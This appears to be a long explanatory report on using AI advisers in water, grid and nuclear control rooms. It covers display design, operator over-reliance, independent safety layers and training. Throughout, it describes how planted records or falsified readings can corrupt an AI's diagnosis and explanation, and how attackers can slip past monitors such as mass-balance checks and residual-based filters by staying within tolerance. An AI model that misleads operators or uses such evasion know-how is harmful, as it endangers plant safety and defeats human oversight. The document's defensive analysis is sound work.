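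An attacker can remove the benefit of AI advice without making it wrong very often because, unlike ordinary errors, an attack can target the cases where a mistake does the most damage. Suppose the attacker corrupts the advice in 15 of the 65 cases where both the operator and the AI would have been right. If the operator resists wrong advice as often as before, the final score drops from 84 to 75, which is what the operator would have achieved alone, even though the AI is still right in 70 cases out of 100.

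A high accuracy rate is therefore not enough to justify putting an adviser in a control room. Plant managers also need to know how often their own operators catch the adviser's mistakes, and none of these experiments measured that with licensed operators. Experienced operators might catch more mistakes than students because they know what a normal reading looks like and have seen instruments fail. But experience might equally have taught them that the adviser is nearly always right, which would make them less likely to question it.

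## What should operators see beside an AI recommendation?

Operators can catch a mistaken AI recommendation only if they have something to check it against. A display could, for example, show the readings behind a diagnosis or a second possible explanation. Each addition also takes attention away from the plant. Researchers have tested few of these designs with working operators.

Suppose the water in the tank really is rising, but the AI has read the planted maintenance records about a drifting sensor. A bad display would show a green box with the words "Sensor drift, 95% confidence: recalibrate level sensor", a fluent paragraph of reasons and a large "Accept" button. The flow readings would be two pages away. The tank would overflow in two hours, but the operator would see no reason in the box to doubt the recommendation.

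### Raw values beside the conclusion

The simplest improvement is to show the relevant readings, here the level and the two flows, next to the diagnosis. The flows account for the whole rise in level, so the sensor is probably right and the diagnosis wrong. Raw values help most when the AI has drawn a bad conclusion from good data.

Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes operators making this kind of comparison at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. Koster watched eight of them over two half shifts. In one incident, the load on a line climbed to 120%, although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator compared the forecast with live measurements and found a plant producing 70 megawatts after declaring it would produce none. Koster concludes that tools which condense data speed up planning but distance operators from details they often need to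 check. Checking took a lot of time and effort because the figures were in separate systems.

During urgent overloads, the operators sometimes watched only the bars showing how heavily the lines were loaded, and extra information got in their way. A designer therefore has to pick the few readings that could contradict the recommendation, rather than show everything.

People can also misread the evidence behind a conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not, so agreement did not make its advice more reliable. Yet participants who could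 see the assessments agree followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

In a plant, agreement between independent instruments is evidence unless an attacker has falsified them all, so operators should give it some weight. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means. But operators need the tank's readings to follow the process, so the display should show those even when they agree. Operators have less need for an "all sources agree" badge.

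### Provenance, data age and missing inputs

Provenance is a record of where a value or statement came from and what has altered it. If the AI claims that a tank's sensor has drifted before, the display might list 12 maintenance records, all added this week under one contractor's login. The single login is suspicious, but an operator who saw only a count of 12 matching cases could find the claim convincing. The list has to come from the records system, because a language model that produces a false claim can also produce a false source for it.

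*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists traceability as an industrial requirement for AI agents that run grid simulations. CISA and its partner agencies recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from any person's. Neither source tests whether an operator in the middle of a fault would open the list and notice the login. Opening it for every claim would be slow, but a one-line summary, such as "12 records, one author, all added since Monday", would take a few seconds to read.

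The age of a reading matters when a lost connection leaves an old value on the screen. If the level is rising at 1 metre an hour, a ten-minute-old reading is wrong by about 17 centimetres. With the outlet closed, the level rises at 6 metres an hour and the error is a metre. The display should flag old data sooner when the process can change quickly, and measure age from when the sensor took the reading, not from when the screen last refreshed. At TenneT, Koster found that forecasts ran only every one to three hours, which operators said limited the forecasts' use in real time. A displayed age takes almost no attention to read, but it offers little protection against an attacker who replays old readings with new timestamps.

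An AI system may also keep giving advice after losing one of its inputs. If the tank forecast has replaced a dead outflow meter with last month's average, the display should show this. The design in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) includes the results of signal checks, so operators can see whether a faulty instrument might explain the symptoms. Such notices must be selective, because operators will learn to ignore them if one appears for every two-second gap in the data.

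### How sure is the AI?

A calibrated confidence value matches how often the AI is right. Of 100 diagnoses marked 90%, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, operators who believe the number will check too few of them. A good value should help operators spend their limited time on the doubtful cases.

A plant can compare past confidence values with what engineers later found, but serious faults are rare, so there are few cases to compare. If an AI made ten diagnoses with 90% confidence and all were correct, its true accuracy could still be much lower. An AI that was right only 75% of the time would get all ten right in about one of every 18 sets of ten. Cho and Lee add that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, which is when an operator would most want a reliable number.

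Confidence values also tend to depend on the readings being true. For a forecast, a range can be more informative than a percentage. Suppose each flow meter is accurate to within 2%. With true readings, the tank is forecast to overflow in between 1 hour 40 minutes and 2 hours 35 minutes. With the outflow reading falsified to 115, a single forecast of eight hours looks precise and safe, but the range runs from four hours to more than five days. This range still excludes the true answer of two hours, but its width shows the operator that the two flows are too close together for the forecast to be reliable.

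### Evidence for and against several explanations

Most AI advisers give one answer and justify it, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any. This is meant to keep people from settling on a single explanation too early.

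One way to score the evidence is to ask how much more likely an observation is under one hypothesis than under the alternatives:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose the tank's inflow exceeds its outflow in 90% of cases where the level is really rising but in only 5% of cases where the sensor is drifting. The ratio is 18, and its base-10 logarithm gives a weight of +1.26 in favour of a real rise. Suppose also that the sensor has a record of drift in 20% of real rises and 60% of drift cases, which gives a weight of −0.48. The weights add up to +0.78, so the two observations together favour a real rise by six to one.

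Adding the weights is valid only if the observations are independent. If the software treated 12 planted records as 12 separate observations, they would contribute −5.7 and outweigh the flow meters' +1.26. The formula in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies each weight by an importance factor, so an operator who noticed that all 12 records came from one login could set their importance to zero.

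Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence about all three price levels and no prediction.

| Average result | Prediction and its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence about all three prices |
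|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a right prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Showing the evidence about every price made people much less likely to share the AI's mistakes, without taking significantly more time. It also made them somewhat more likely to miss its correct answers. The net effect was good in this experiment because the AI was wrong about half of the houses. If it had been wrong about only 5 in 100 houses and people had behaved the same way, showing the evidence would have prevented about one shared mistake and led people to reject correct advice about six times. By this estimate, it reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A control room might still show the evidence for a more accurate AI if following wrong advice does far more harm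 than rejecting correct advice.

Evidence can mislead people just as a recommendation can. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and in a follow-up experiment everyone who saw the evidence about all three prices chose that price. Someone who can falsify the readings or records could deliberately create misleading evidence like this.

### GridOptions

TenneT's GridOptions is an unusually well-documented example of a tool that gives operators several choices in a real control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which dealt with congestion, when a line is expected to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can often relieve the line cheaply by changing connections inside substations to reroute power. The developers describe the tool as AI, but this version used fast calculation and search, and machine learning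 was still only planned.

The tool worked from forecasts the evening before, for a part of the grid with nine controllable substations. It searched for plans that kept line loading low, both normally and after the loss of any one component, and that needed little switching. These aims conflict. In one example, leaving the normal connections in place would have overloaded lines for many hours, while an alternative left only one overload but required operators to switch equipment.

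A table on the operator's dashboard shows each plan hour by hour, with the highest line loading and the number of substations to change. Values that pass a warning threshold appear in yellow or red. Operators can open the detailed calculations behind any plan. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

The software's selection step left 20 to 30 plans a day. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, so a new set every evening risked overloading them. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which the tool checks against each day's forecast. Staff revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. A control room copying this approach for live faults would probably need an even shorter list, because its operators would not have an evening to compare plans.

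Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, say that GridOptions applies evaluative AI and so reduces over-reliance and under-reliance. Calling it evaluative AI is reasonable, because operators can compare each plan's advantages and drawbacks. But the claim about reliance is unsupported, because neither paper measures how often operators accept bad plans or reject good ones. Leyli-abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does not quantify uncertainty or let operators enter their own plan for comparison, although exploring one's own hypotheses is central to Miller's idea of evaluative AI. Viebahn co-wrote both papers and was Koster's mentor at TenneT, so the published accounts come largely from people close to the project.

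In Koster's account of the missed overload, the forecasting software forecast no power from the plant that was producing 70 megawatts. GridOptions uses data from that software, so every plan on its list would presumably have contained the same error. Offering several options keeps operators from fixing on one answer, but it can't correct an error they all share.

In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed switching plans to operators and asked whether they would use each one and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into rules for the software. Comparable tools elsewhere are less advanced. Britain's grid operator, NESO, found that they were used only in tests or for limited control room support, and that their user interfaces were underdeveloped.

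### Asking for the operator's judgement first

A display with several explanations may still show one first. In Cho and Lee's design, the top diagnosis appears in a yellow panel, and the alternatives and their confidence values appear only when the operator selects it. This saves space, but the operator sees the AI's top diagnosis before considering any others.

Early advice may discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. This happened whether the advice was optional or appeared by default. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. "I don't know yet" is often the right answer for an operator because it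 leads to checking the gauge.

A display can ask for the operator's view before revealing the AI's. For the tank, the choices might be "real rise", "sensor fault" and "not sure". In their review of earlier work, Le and colleagues report that asking first reduces over-reliance on wrong advice. They also report that radiologists who judged first made less use of advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) similarly describes experienced radiologists as more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. Experienced operators may well do the same.

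The question also takes a few seconds, which hardly matter when the tank has two hours left but might after a turbine trips. A plant should therefore reserve the question for decisions that are slow to develop and hard to reverse. In those cases it also improves security, because a corrupted adviser cannot influence an answer the operator has already given. The plant also gets a record of both answers, which it can use to calculate how often its operators resist wrong advice.

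### Fixed fields in place of free text

A form with fixed fields for active alarms, contradictory readings and missing data makes omissions easier to see than a prose summary, which can leave out an alarm without any visible gap. Restricting the output also limits what planted instructions can do, as the tests on security assistants showed.

The grid-planning agent in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) works within such limits. Its language model receives a list of commands, the type of value each one takes, rules for checking those values and a required response format. An operator's display could go further by having ordinary software fill in the number of active alarms from the alarm system. If the AI described two alarms when the system counted three, the operator would see the discrepancy.

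A form with fixed fields can still contain a false value, such as an overflow height of 9 metres for a tank that overflows at 8. It may also have no field for some information, such as a colleague's report of a strange smell in the pump room. A short notes box would help, provided the display marks which notes the AI wrote. No experiment described here shows that operators find more errors with fixed fields, so the argument for them is based on reasoning about how omissions happen.

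### Sending handled alerts back for review

If an AI system handles routine alerts by itself, the operator may never see a recommendation to question. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a safeguard for submarines, where a busy sailor would oversee the security of a network of nearly a thousand devices. The system would estimate the crew's workload from data such as depth and nearby traffic, and would handle more low-value alerts automatically when the crew was busy.

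The system might hide something important, or the sailor might get used to approving whatever it does. Conklin and colleagues therefore require the system to keep the AI's reasoning for every alert it handles alone, so that someone can later inspect the decision to hide it. They also require it to send a sample of these alerts back for human review at regular intervals, to keep people in practice. They suggest industrial control as another use, but have not tested the system or specified how large the sample should be.

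Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 alerts a day at the water works, and operators review a random 20, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes each. If an outdated model wrongly dismisses 100 alerts in one day, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker hides a single alert, the chance is 2%. Random review is therefore much more likely to reveal a widespread problem than a targeted attack. Operators could improve their chances of catching an attack by reviewing every dismissed alert about a high water level and sampling the rest.

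The workload estimate could be a target. Conklin and colleagues include the number of alerts among its inputs, but they also warn, in a table, that an adversary may influence alert volume. An attacker could send hundreds of trivial alerts to make the crew look busy, so that the system shows them less. The design partly counters this by lowering the threshold for showing alerts when outside connections are active.

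### Do explanations help?

CISA and its partner agencies recommend explainable AI and advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how a system reached its output, so that people can validate it. If an assistant recommends closing the outlet on tank 3 because of a procedure for tank 4, the operator can spot the mistake at once. Without the reason, the recommendation would look like an instruction. The same guidance says it is an "open question" whether current explainability techniques would be adequate for OT.

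Experiments give less support to explanations that mainly give reasons for the AI's answer. In the drone-alert study, these explanations helped people correct their own mistakes but made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations made people's decisions about cars more accurate by making them follow the AI more often in general. This raises average accuracy when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't help people recognise when the AI is wrong.

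Expertise may not be enough to protect people from wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation, 66% of the tutors' decisions were wrong, compared with 76% of the public's. When it added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This only suggests that fluent reasoning can cancel an expert's advantage, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equal.

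Explanations also raise a security objection, because whoever controls the AI's output may also control its explanation. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list misleading summaries, distorted rankings and suppressed warnings among the failures an adversary can cause without breaking into the underlying systems. In the tank example, the planted records produce both the false diagnosis and the reason for believing it, so even a perfectly accurate account of the AI's reasoning could still help the attacker. Conklin and colleagues note that, even without an attacker, the reasoning models write out is often unfaithful to the computation behind their answers.

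This objection rules out treating an explanation as independent confirmation. It is much weaker when the explanation directs the operator to something the AI doesn't control, such as a named instrument or the original procedure. Control room staff should ask for such references and treat persuasive prose as a risk.

### A better display for the tank

A better display would start with facts from ordinary software: "Level 6.0 m, measured 4 seconds ago, rising 1.0 m/h. Inflow 120, outflow 100. Overflow in 1 h 40 min to 2 h 35 min." Below this, it would show the question "Do you think the rise is real?" The inlet valve controls would work whether or not the operator answered, so the question could not delay an urgent action.

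The AI's assessment would then appear as two short columns. The "real rise" column would show that the flows match the rising level, with no evidence against. The "sensor drift" column would list the 12 maintenance records as evidence in favour, marked "one author, all added this week", and the flow readings as evidence against. The suggested next step would be to send someone to read the gauge on the tank wall.

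An operator might need a minute to read this display but could accept the advice in the green box in a second. The display is also an untested sketch. If an attacker had altered the level and flow readings to be consistent with a slow, harmless rise, both columns would be wrong, and only the gauge on the wall would show the true water level.

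## What protects the plant if both the AI and the operator are deceived?

If an AI and an operator both rely on the same false level reading, the operator's approval of the AI's recommendation does not add a second check on the decision. Any remaining protection has to work without that reading.

### When a second check adds little

Suppose the AI misses 10% of dangerous situations and the operator also misses 10%. Then:

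chance that both miss = chance that the AI misses × chance that the operator misses when the AI has missed

Suppose the AI and the operator each miss 10% of dangerous situations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 1% of dangerous situations. If the operator fails whenever the AI does, both miss 10%, and the approval step catches none of the situations the AI missed.

In a real control room, the AI and the operator probably share some of their mistakes but not all. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous situations, including 5% in which a corrupted source deceives both, and their other mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss about 5.3%. Adding a second, equally good operator who looks at the same screens only reduces this to 5.0%. Adding instead an instrument that also misses 10%, but has nothing in common with the other checks, reduces it to 0.5%.

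*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for pairing people with imperfect AI. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI system catches 70%, together they miss only 6%. The paper also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The argument is a good one for ordinary mistakes, but it depends on the person and the AI making largely unrelated errors. If a shared false reading deceives both, they could miss as many as 20% of hazards, which is no better than the person alone. Giving the person and the AI separate data may not be enough, because an operator who sees the AI's answer first may adopt it.

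### Independent instruments

Several safeguards can depend on one instrument without anyone noticing. In December 2005, the level gauge stuck on a tank that was filling with petrol overnight at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The displayed level stopped rising at 3:05 am, according to *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain. Three high-level alarms used that gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate switch should have shut off the petrol, but it did not work because the installers had left out a padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. The vapour exploded soon after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

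The gauge at Buncefield stuck by accident, but an attacker who froze it would have disabled the same three alarms. The switch was independent of the gauge and would have stopped the filling if it had worked. The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months, so the depot was relying more heavily on the switch, which nobody knew was not working. An independent device therefore needs regular tests under realistic conditions.

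A second level sensor on the water tank is an independent indication only if it has its own cable and display. CISA and its partner agencies suggest checking AI output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against what staff can see and hear. Someone can also walk to the tank and read the gauge on its wall. That works when the tank has two hours left, but not when it has 20 minutes and the nearest employee is half an hour away.

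### Checking the level against the flows

Software can test whether the tank's readings are physically consistent. Water that flows in and doesn't flow out must raise the level:

expected rise per hour = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area = (120 − 100) ÷ 20 = 1 metre

After half an hour the level should be 6.5 metres. If the screen still shows 6, the level reading or a flow reading is false, or water is leaking. The calculation doesn't show which, so the next step is to check an instrument that the calculation doesn't use, such as the wall gauge.

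No meter is exact, so the check needs some tolerance. If each flow meter is accurate to within 2%, the true rise could be anywhere from 0.78 to 1.22 metres an hour. If the software also allows 5 centimetres for waves and errors in the level sensor, it would still flag a frozen level reading within about four minutes.

A patient attacker can exploit the tolerance by making the displayed level rise at 0.78 metres an hour. The display would then show about 7.6 metres when the tank overflowed. An alarm that went off when the false reading reached 7.5 metres would give the operator only five minutes' warning.

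The supervisors at Buncefield could not have done this calculation, because they had no display of the flow in the pipeline filling the tank. In theory they could have worked out the flow from how fast the gauge reading was rising, but a flow calculated from the level can't be used to check the level. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed.

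### A running estimate for nuclear operators

A Kalman filter makes this kind of comparison continuously. It predicts the next reading from a model of the process and the settings of the pumps and valves, then corrects the prediction when the reading arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

In the simplest case, K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the reading counts. Suppose the filter updates every six minutes and the tank's level reading has just frozen at 6.00 metres, while the prediction is 6.10. Engineers call the gap between the reading and the prediction, here 0.10 metres, the residual. If K is 0.5, the new estimate is 6.05 metres, halfway between the prediction and the false reading.

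In *Development of a method for securing the operator's situation awareness* (2022), Lee, Song and colleagues modified the filter to give less weight to a reading whose residual stays large. With K reduced to 0.05, the estimated tank level would be 6.095 metres, close to the true level. The team designed the filter for nuclear operators, whose emergency procedures cover equipment failures but not compromised computers.

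They tested it on a simulated reactor connected to real controllers, pumps and valves. The attacks falsified the water level in the pressuriser, a vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. They treated any residual above half a metre as a sign of manipulation. A sudden jump in the displayed level was obvious even under the old procedure, but a slow, false decline was more dangerous. Operators following the old procedure added unneeded water, which raised the real level. Under a revised procedure, operators had to check the safety readings when the residual passed the threshold. The filter's estimate then showed that the level was really rising, in time for them to prevent a sharp increase.

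The study covered two attacks on one reading and doesn't report how many operators took part, so it is better evidence about the filter than about people. The threshold would also be too high for the water tank, where a frozen level reading would take half an hour to produce a half-metre gap.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate becomes less reliable if an attacker alters more than half the measurements or falsifies the data about what the pumps and valves are doing. An attacker who understands the plant and the detector well enough can also choose false readings that leave the residual unchanged. The researchers assume nobody could know a nuclear plant that thoroughly. This assumption looks optimistic given Langner's conclusion that Stuxnet's makers rehearsed on a working copy of the centrifuge system.

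### Comparing every controller in the plant

The more equipment a check covers, the more an attacker has to falsify. *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2018) presents SCADMAN, a monitor that runs a copy of every controller's program alongside a model of the physical process. It calculates which readings and commands are possible at each moment and raises an alarm if a controller reports anything else. For example, if a compromised controller secretly opens a valve, another controller should measure the extra water.

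SCADMAN detected all 36 attacks in seven days of data from a small but real water treatment plant with six stages, each run by its own controller. It also detected replayed readings of the kind Stuxnet used.

The first version of the monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.36%, which could produce about 1,800 false alarms across almost 500,000 data points, because real valves and pumps sometimes acted slightly earlier or later than the model predicted. The team then made the monitor repeat its calculations with each sensor reading slightly higher and slightly lower, and accept any command that resulted. This eliminated the false alarms when the monitor tolerated an error of 5 millimetres in tank level. However, the researchers used the same data to confirm that tolerance, so the monitor may still raise false alarms at another plant.

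SCADMAN can't identify which controller is compromised. It also needs at least one uncompromised controller that measures the effects of the others' actions, and a secure connection to that controller. An attacker who controls all six controllers could report consistent but false data for the whole plant.

Slow changes are another weakness, because the monitor uses each accepted reading as the starting point for its next prediction. The level in the example tank rises by 0.28 millimetres a second, so a monitor that restarted its prediction every second and tolerated an error of 5 millimetres would never detect a frozen reading. If it restarted once a minute instead, the gap would reach 17 millimetres. Adepu and colleagues suggest comparing over longer periods, although this makes the predictions less precise. They also expect the safety limits in the controllers' programs to prevent a slow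 attack from causing serious harm, but those limits offer little protection if they use the same drifting reading.

### Safety systems outside normal control

All of these checks still need somebody to act on the alarm, but the tank's mechanical float switch closes the inlet at 7.5 metres without human action.

Separation has to include the sensors as well as the software. The attackers in the 2026 US campaign could disable shutdown logic because it ran on controllers they had reached. At Natanz, Stuxnet seems to have defeated the separate relief-valve controllers through their pressure sensors. Nuclear plants go further than most, with manual backups for protecting the plant and some safety functions on analogue equipment that a cyberattack can't affect, as Lee and colleagues describe. Adding AI to this layer would undo much of the benefit, and CISA and its partners say language models "almost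 certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

A safety device protects only against the hazard its designers had in mind. Suppose false readings convince the operator that the tank is about to overflow, and the operator closes the inlet. The tank actually holds 120 cubic metres, and customers use 100 an hour, so it runs dry in 72 minutes. The high-level switch would not prevent this, so the plant would need a second device for low levels, such as one that starts a backup supply.

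### Limits on what anyone can order

Plants can also block dangerous commands before they reach the equipment. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a method called shielding, in which separate software intercepts each proposed action and changes or replaces any that would break a safety rule. The shield does not depend on how the AI arrived at the proposal, so it can still work when the AI is corrupted. *SiLR* (2026), a design for AI agents that manage power grids, assumes that the language model is compromised.

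Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, proposed a shield for software that adjusts a plant's cyber-defences. The proposal includes a catalogue of permitted actions, each with the equipment it affects, the approval it needs, a maximum duration and a way to undo it. Extra logging on one gateway for 30 minutes would qualify, but "block suspicious traffic" is too vague. An independent shield then applies a simple rule:

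action carried out = the proposed action if it passes every safety check; otherwise, a fixed safe action

In a simulation of 1,000 attacks on a small factory, attackers affected the physical process in 3.3% of cases with the system in place, compared with 24.7% under the factory's existing fixed defences. These figures do not measure the shield's benefit, because every strategy compared obeyed the same safety rules. The system changes security settings such as login requirements, not pumps or valves.

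*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the process itself. After a fault, language models propose a recovery plan. Other software simulates the plan and checks it against the plant's interlocks, its operating limits and what the equipment can physically do. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. Two small OpenAI models found valid plans quickly enough for a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor, but the tests involved faults rather than attacks.

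A shield could reject any command that would make the tank overflow within an hour. Closing the outlet when the level is 6 metres would cause an overflow in 20 minutes, so the shield would stop the wrong-tank procedure. It should check commands from the operator as well as the AI, because an operator can type in the AI's bad advice. But if an attacker had made the level read 1 metre, the shield would calculate 70 minutes until overflow and allow the command. A simpler rule, wired into the valves so that closing the outlet also closes the inlet, needs no readings.

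A shield can't block inaction either. If a false forecast of eight hours persuades the operator to leave the tank for the next shift, the shield has no command to reject. Ghanem suggests keeping the current settings as one possible safe action, which is sensible for network defences but would let a filling tank overflow.

### One-way links

For data that leaves the plant, CISA and its partners recommend one-way links, which let no traffic back in, and a holding area where staff can audit the transfers. Lee and colleagues cite a similar rule for nuclear plants, under which data may flow only from more protected systems to less protected ones. In 2003, a computer worm flooded the network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States, and safety information was unavailable for five hours. A one-way link should stop a worm on the business network from entering the plant through that connection.

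The link doesn't make the data true, and it can't stop the operator from acting on the AI's advice. Plants also need software updates and new procedures, and anyone who carries them in on a laptop or USB stick bypasses the link.

### Going back to conventional control

The same agencies advise plants to set thresholds for when to stop using AI output and return to conventional automation or manual control. They are especially cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For the tank, the system might withdraw the AI forecast if any of its inputs is more than a minute old, or if the forecast differs by more than 15 minutes from a simple calculation based on the level and flows. The ordinary controller would continue to run the valves.

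Such a threshold can catch a broken or outdated model, but not a forecast that correctly follows from false data. With the outflow reading falsified to 115, the AI and the simple calculation both give eight hours, so the forecast stays on the screen. Switching to the ordinary controller may not help if it reads the same false level. An attacker could also trigger the switch, for example by delaying data, to take away the AI when operators most depend on it. Manual control then protects the plant only if enough staff can still do it.

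### If every false reading agrees

An attacker who freezes the level reading at 6 metres and raises the outflow reading to 120 can get past the mass balance check. Comparing the tank with its neighbours makes the attack harder, because the inflow reading at the next station downstream is still 100 cubic metres an hour. Someone with access to the whole network could falsify that reading as well. The float switch and the wall gauge would still work, because neither is connected to the network.

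| What happens | Mass balance | Software limit on commands | Float switch | Wall gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level frozen at 6 m | Raises an alarm in minutes | Has no command to block | Closes the inlet | Shows the true level |
| Level frozen and outflow raised to match | Finds nothing wrong | Has no command to block | Closes the inlet | Shows the true level |
| AI recommends closing the outlet; readings are true | Finds nothing wrong | Blocks the command | Closes the inlet | Confirms a level the operator already knows |
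| Level and inflow both read too high, so the operator closes the inlet | Finds nothing wrong | Probably allows it | Does nothing | Shows the true level |

If overflow is the main danger and the plant can afford only one of these, a tested float switch is the best choice, because it works even when nobody suspects a problem. The mass balance is a good second choice, since the plant already has the readings and needs only software to compare them.

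The wall gauge protects against the most kinds of deception, but consistent false readings give the operator no reason to check it, so staff would have to read it on a schedule. Hourly readings would reveal the frozen level at least an hour before the tank overflowed. With readings every four hours, staff would reach the gauge before the overflow only about half the time.

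## Which training and procedures prepare operators?

Most operators get some cybersecurity training, but little of it concerns the process they run. They learn to protect passwords and recognise malicious emails. To catch a corrupted AI adviser, they would also have to notice when its advice contradicts process readings, such as a water tank's level and flow, and know what to do next. The most detailed evidence that experienced staff can learn to recognise false data comes from eight air traffic controllers, who had no AI adviser.

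### The Malmö experiment

*Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026) describes a half-day course that Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues gave to eight Swedish controllers at the air traffic control centre in Malmö. The controllers averaged 18 years of experience, and none had ever trained for cyberattacks. The course covered ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed by radio. An attacker can interfere with it by sending false broadcasts.

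A desktop simulator produced six kinds of attack. An aircraft could ignore instructions, report a wrong altitude and speed, stand still for up to 15 seconds, send an invalid or emergency code, turn without being told, or appear twice with the same identity. Each controller completed three 25-minute runs. The first was for practice and did not count. Before the second, the researchers briefly described the attacks. Before the third, they showed an animated video of how each attack looks on screen.

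A controller who identified an attack within a minute earned 100 points. The reward fell by 10 points a minute, to 50 after five minutes. A wrong answer, or none within eight minutes, cost 100. The researchers then weighted the points by how often controllers detected each type of attack, and divided the total by the number of attacks in the run:

points for a correct answer = reward × (1 − detection rate)

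points lost for a miss or wrong answer = 100 × detection rate

The average score rose from −391 in the second run to −199 in the third. Seven of the eight controllers improved, and the change was statistically significant. The best score in either run was −8.

Under this formula an average controller can't score above zero, so negative scores don't mean that the controllers missed most of the attacks. Suppose controllers detect 60% of duplicate aircraft. A fast correct answer earns 40 points and a miss loses 60. A controller who catches six out of ten gains 240 points and loses 240, so any delay pushes the total below zero.

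The formula doesn't account for scores as low as −391, though, because a controller who missed every attack would lose at most 100 points per attack. Lower scores require several penalties for each attack, perhaps because controllers also lost points for accusing ordinary aircraft, but the paper doesn't include an explanation. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores what share of the attacks the controllers caught, and the paper's 48.5% average improvement doesn't mean that they caught 48.5% more attacks.

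The averages also overstate the typical improvement. The median score rose by only 81 points, while three controllers who had done badly in the second run gained more than 300 each. Some of that gain could be luck, because the simulator generated attacks at random. A controller who had an unusually hard second run would probably have had an easier third one and scored higher even without the video.

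The experiment can't separate the effect of the video from that of practice, because all eight controllers watched the video after spending 25 minutes looking for attacks. If four had watched an unrelated film instead, a difference between the groups would have suggested that the video had an effect. Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that practice, instruction or both may have produced the gains. They didn't score ordinary traffic control, so the results don't show whether controllers kept aircraft apart as well as usual while looking for false ones. They also didn't retest the controllers weeks later.

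Three of the eight doubted that the course had improved their awareness or their ability to respond. One said it was hard to stay vigilant for something that almost never happens. Another wanted to speak to pilots by radio, as controllers do at work, instead of typing commands. A third pointed out that their real equipment helps them tell a pilot's mistake from an attack. All eight still thought that simulator data could improve their regular training.

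### What current training leaves out

IFE asked the four nuclear crews it interviewed about their cybersecurity training. According to Nystad, the general topics were passwords, malicious emails and USB sticks. The crews also mentioned topics closer to their work, such as incidents at other plants and mouse pointers that move by themselves. Nystad concludes that operators may be the first to encounter an attack but have had limited training in detecting one from the control room.

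Chowdhury, Nystad and colleagues (2022) found a similar emphasis when they interviewed staff at Norwegian infrastructure companies for *Cybersecurity Training in Norwegian Critical Infrastructure Companies*. Every company offered some training, mostly in basic awareness. Respondents said general staff and managers most urgently needed more, followed by IT staff and then operational staff. That order makes sense for malicious emails, which anyone can receive, but less so for a false level reading, which may reach only the person watching the tank.

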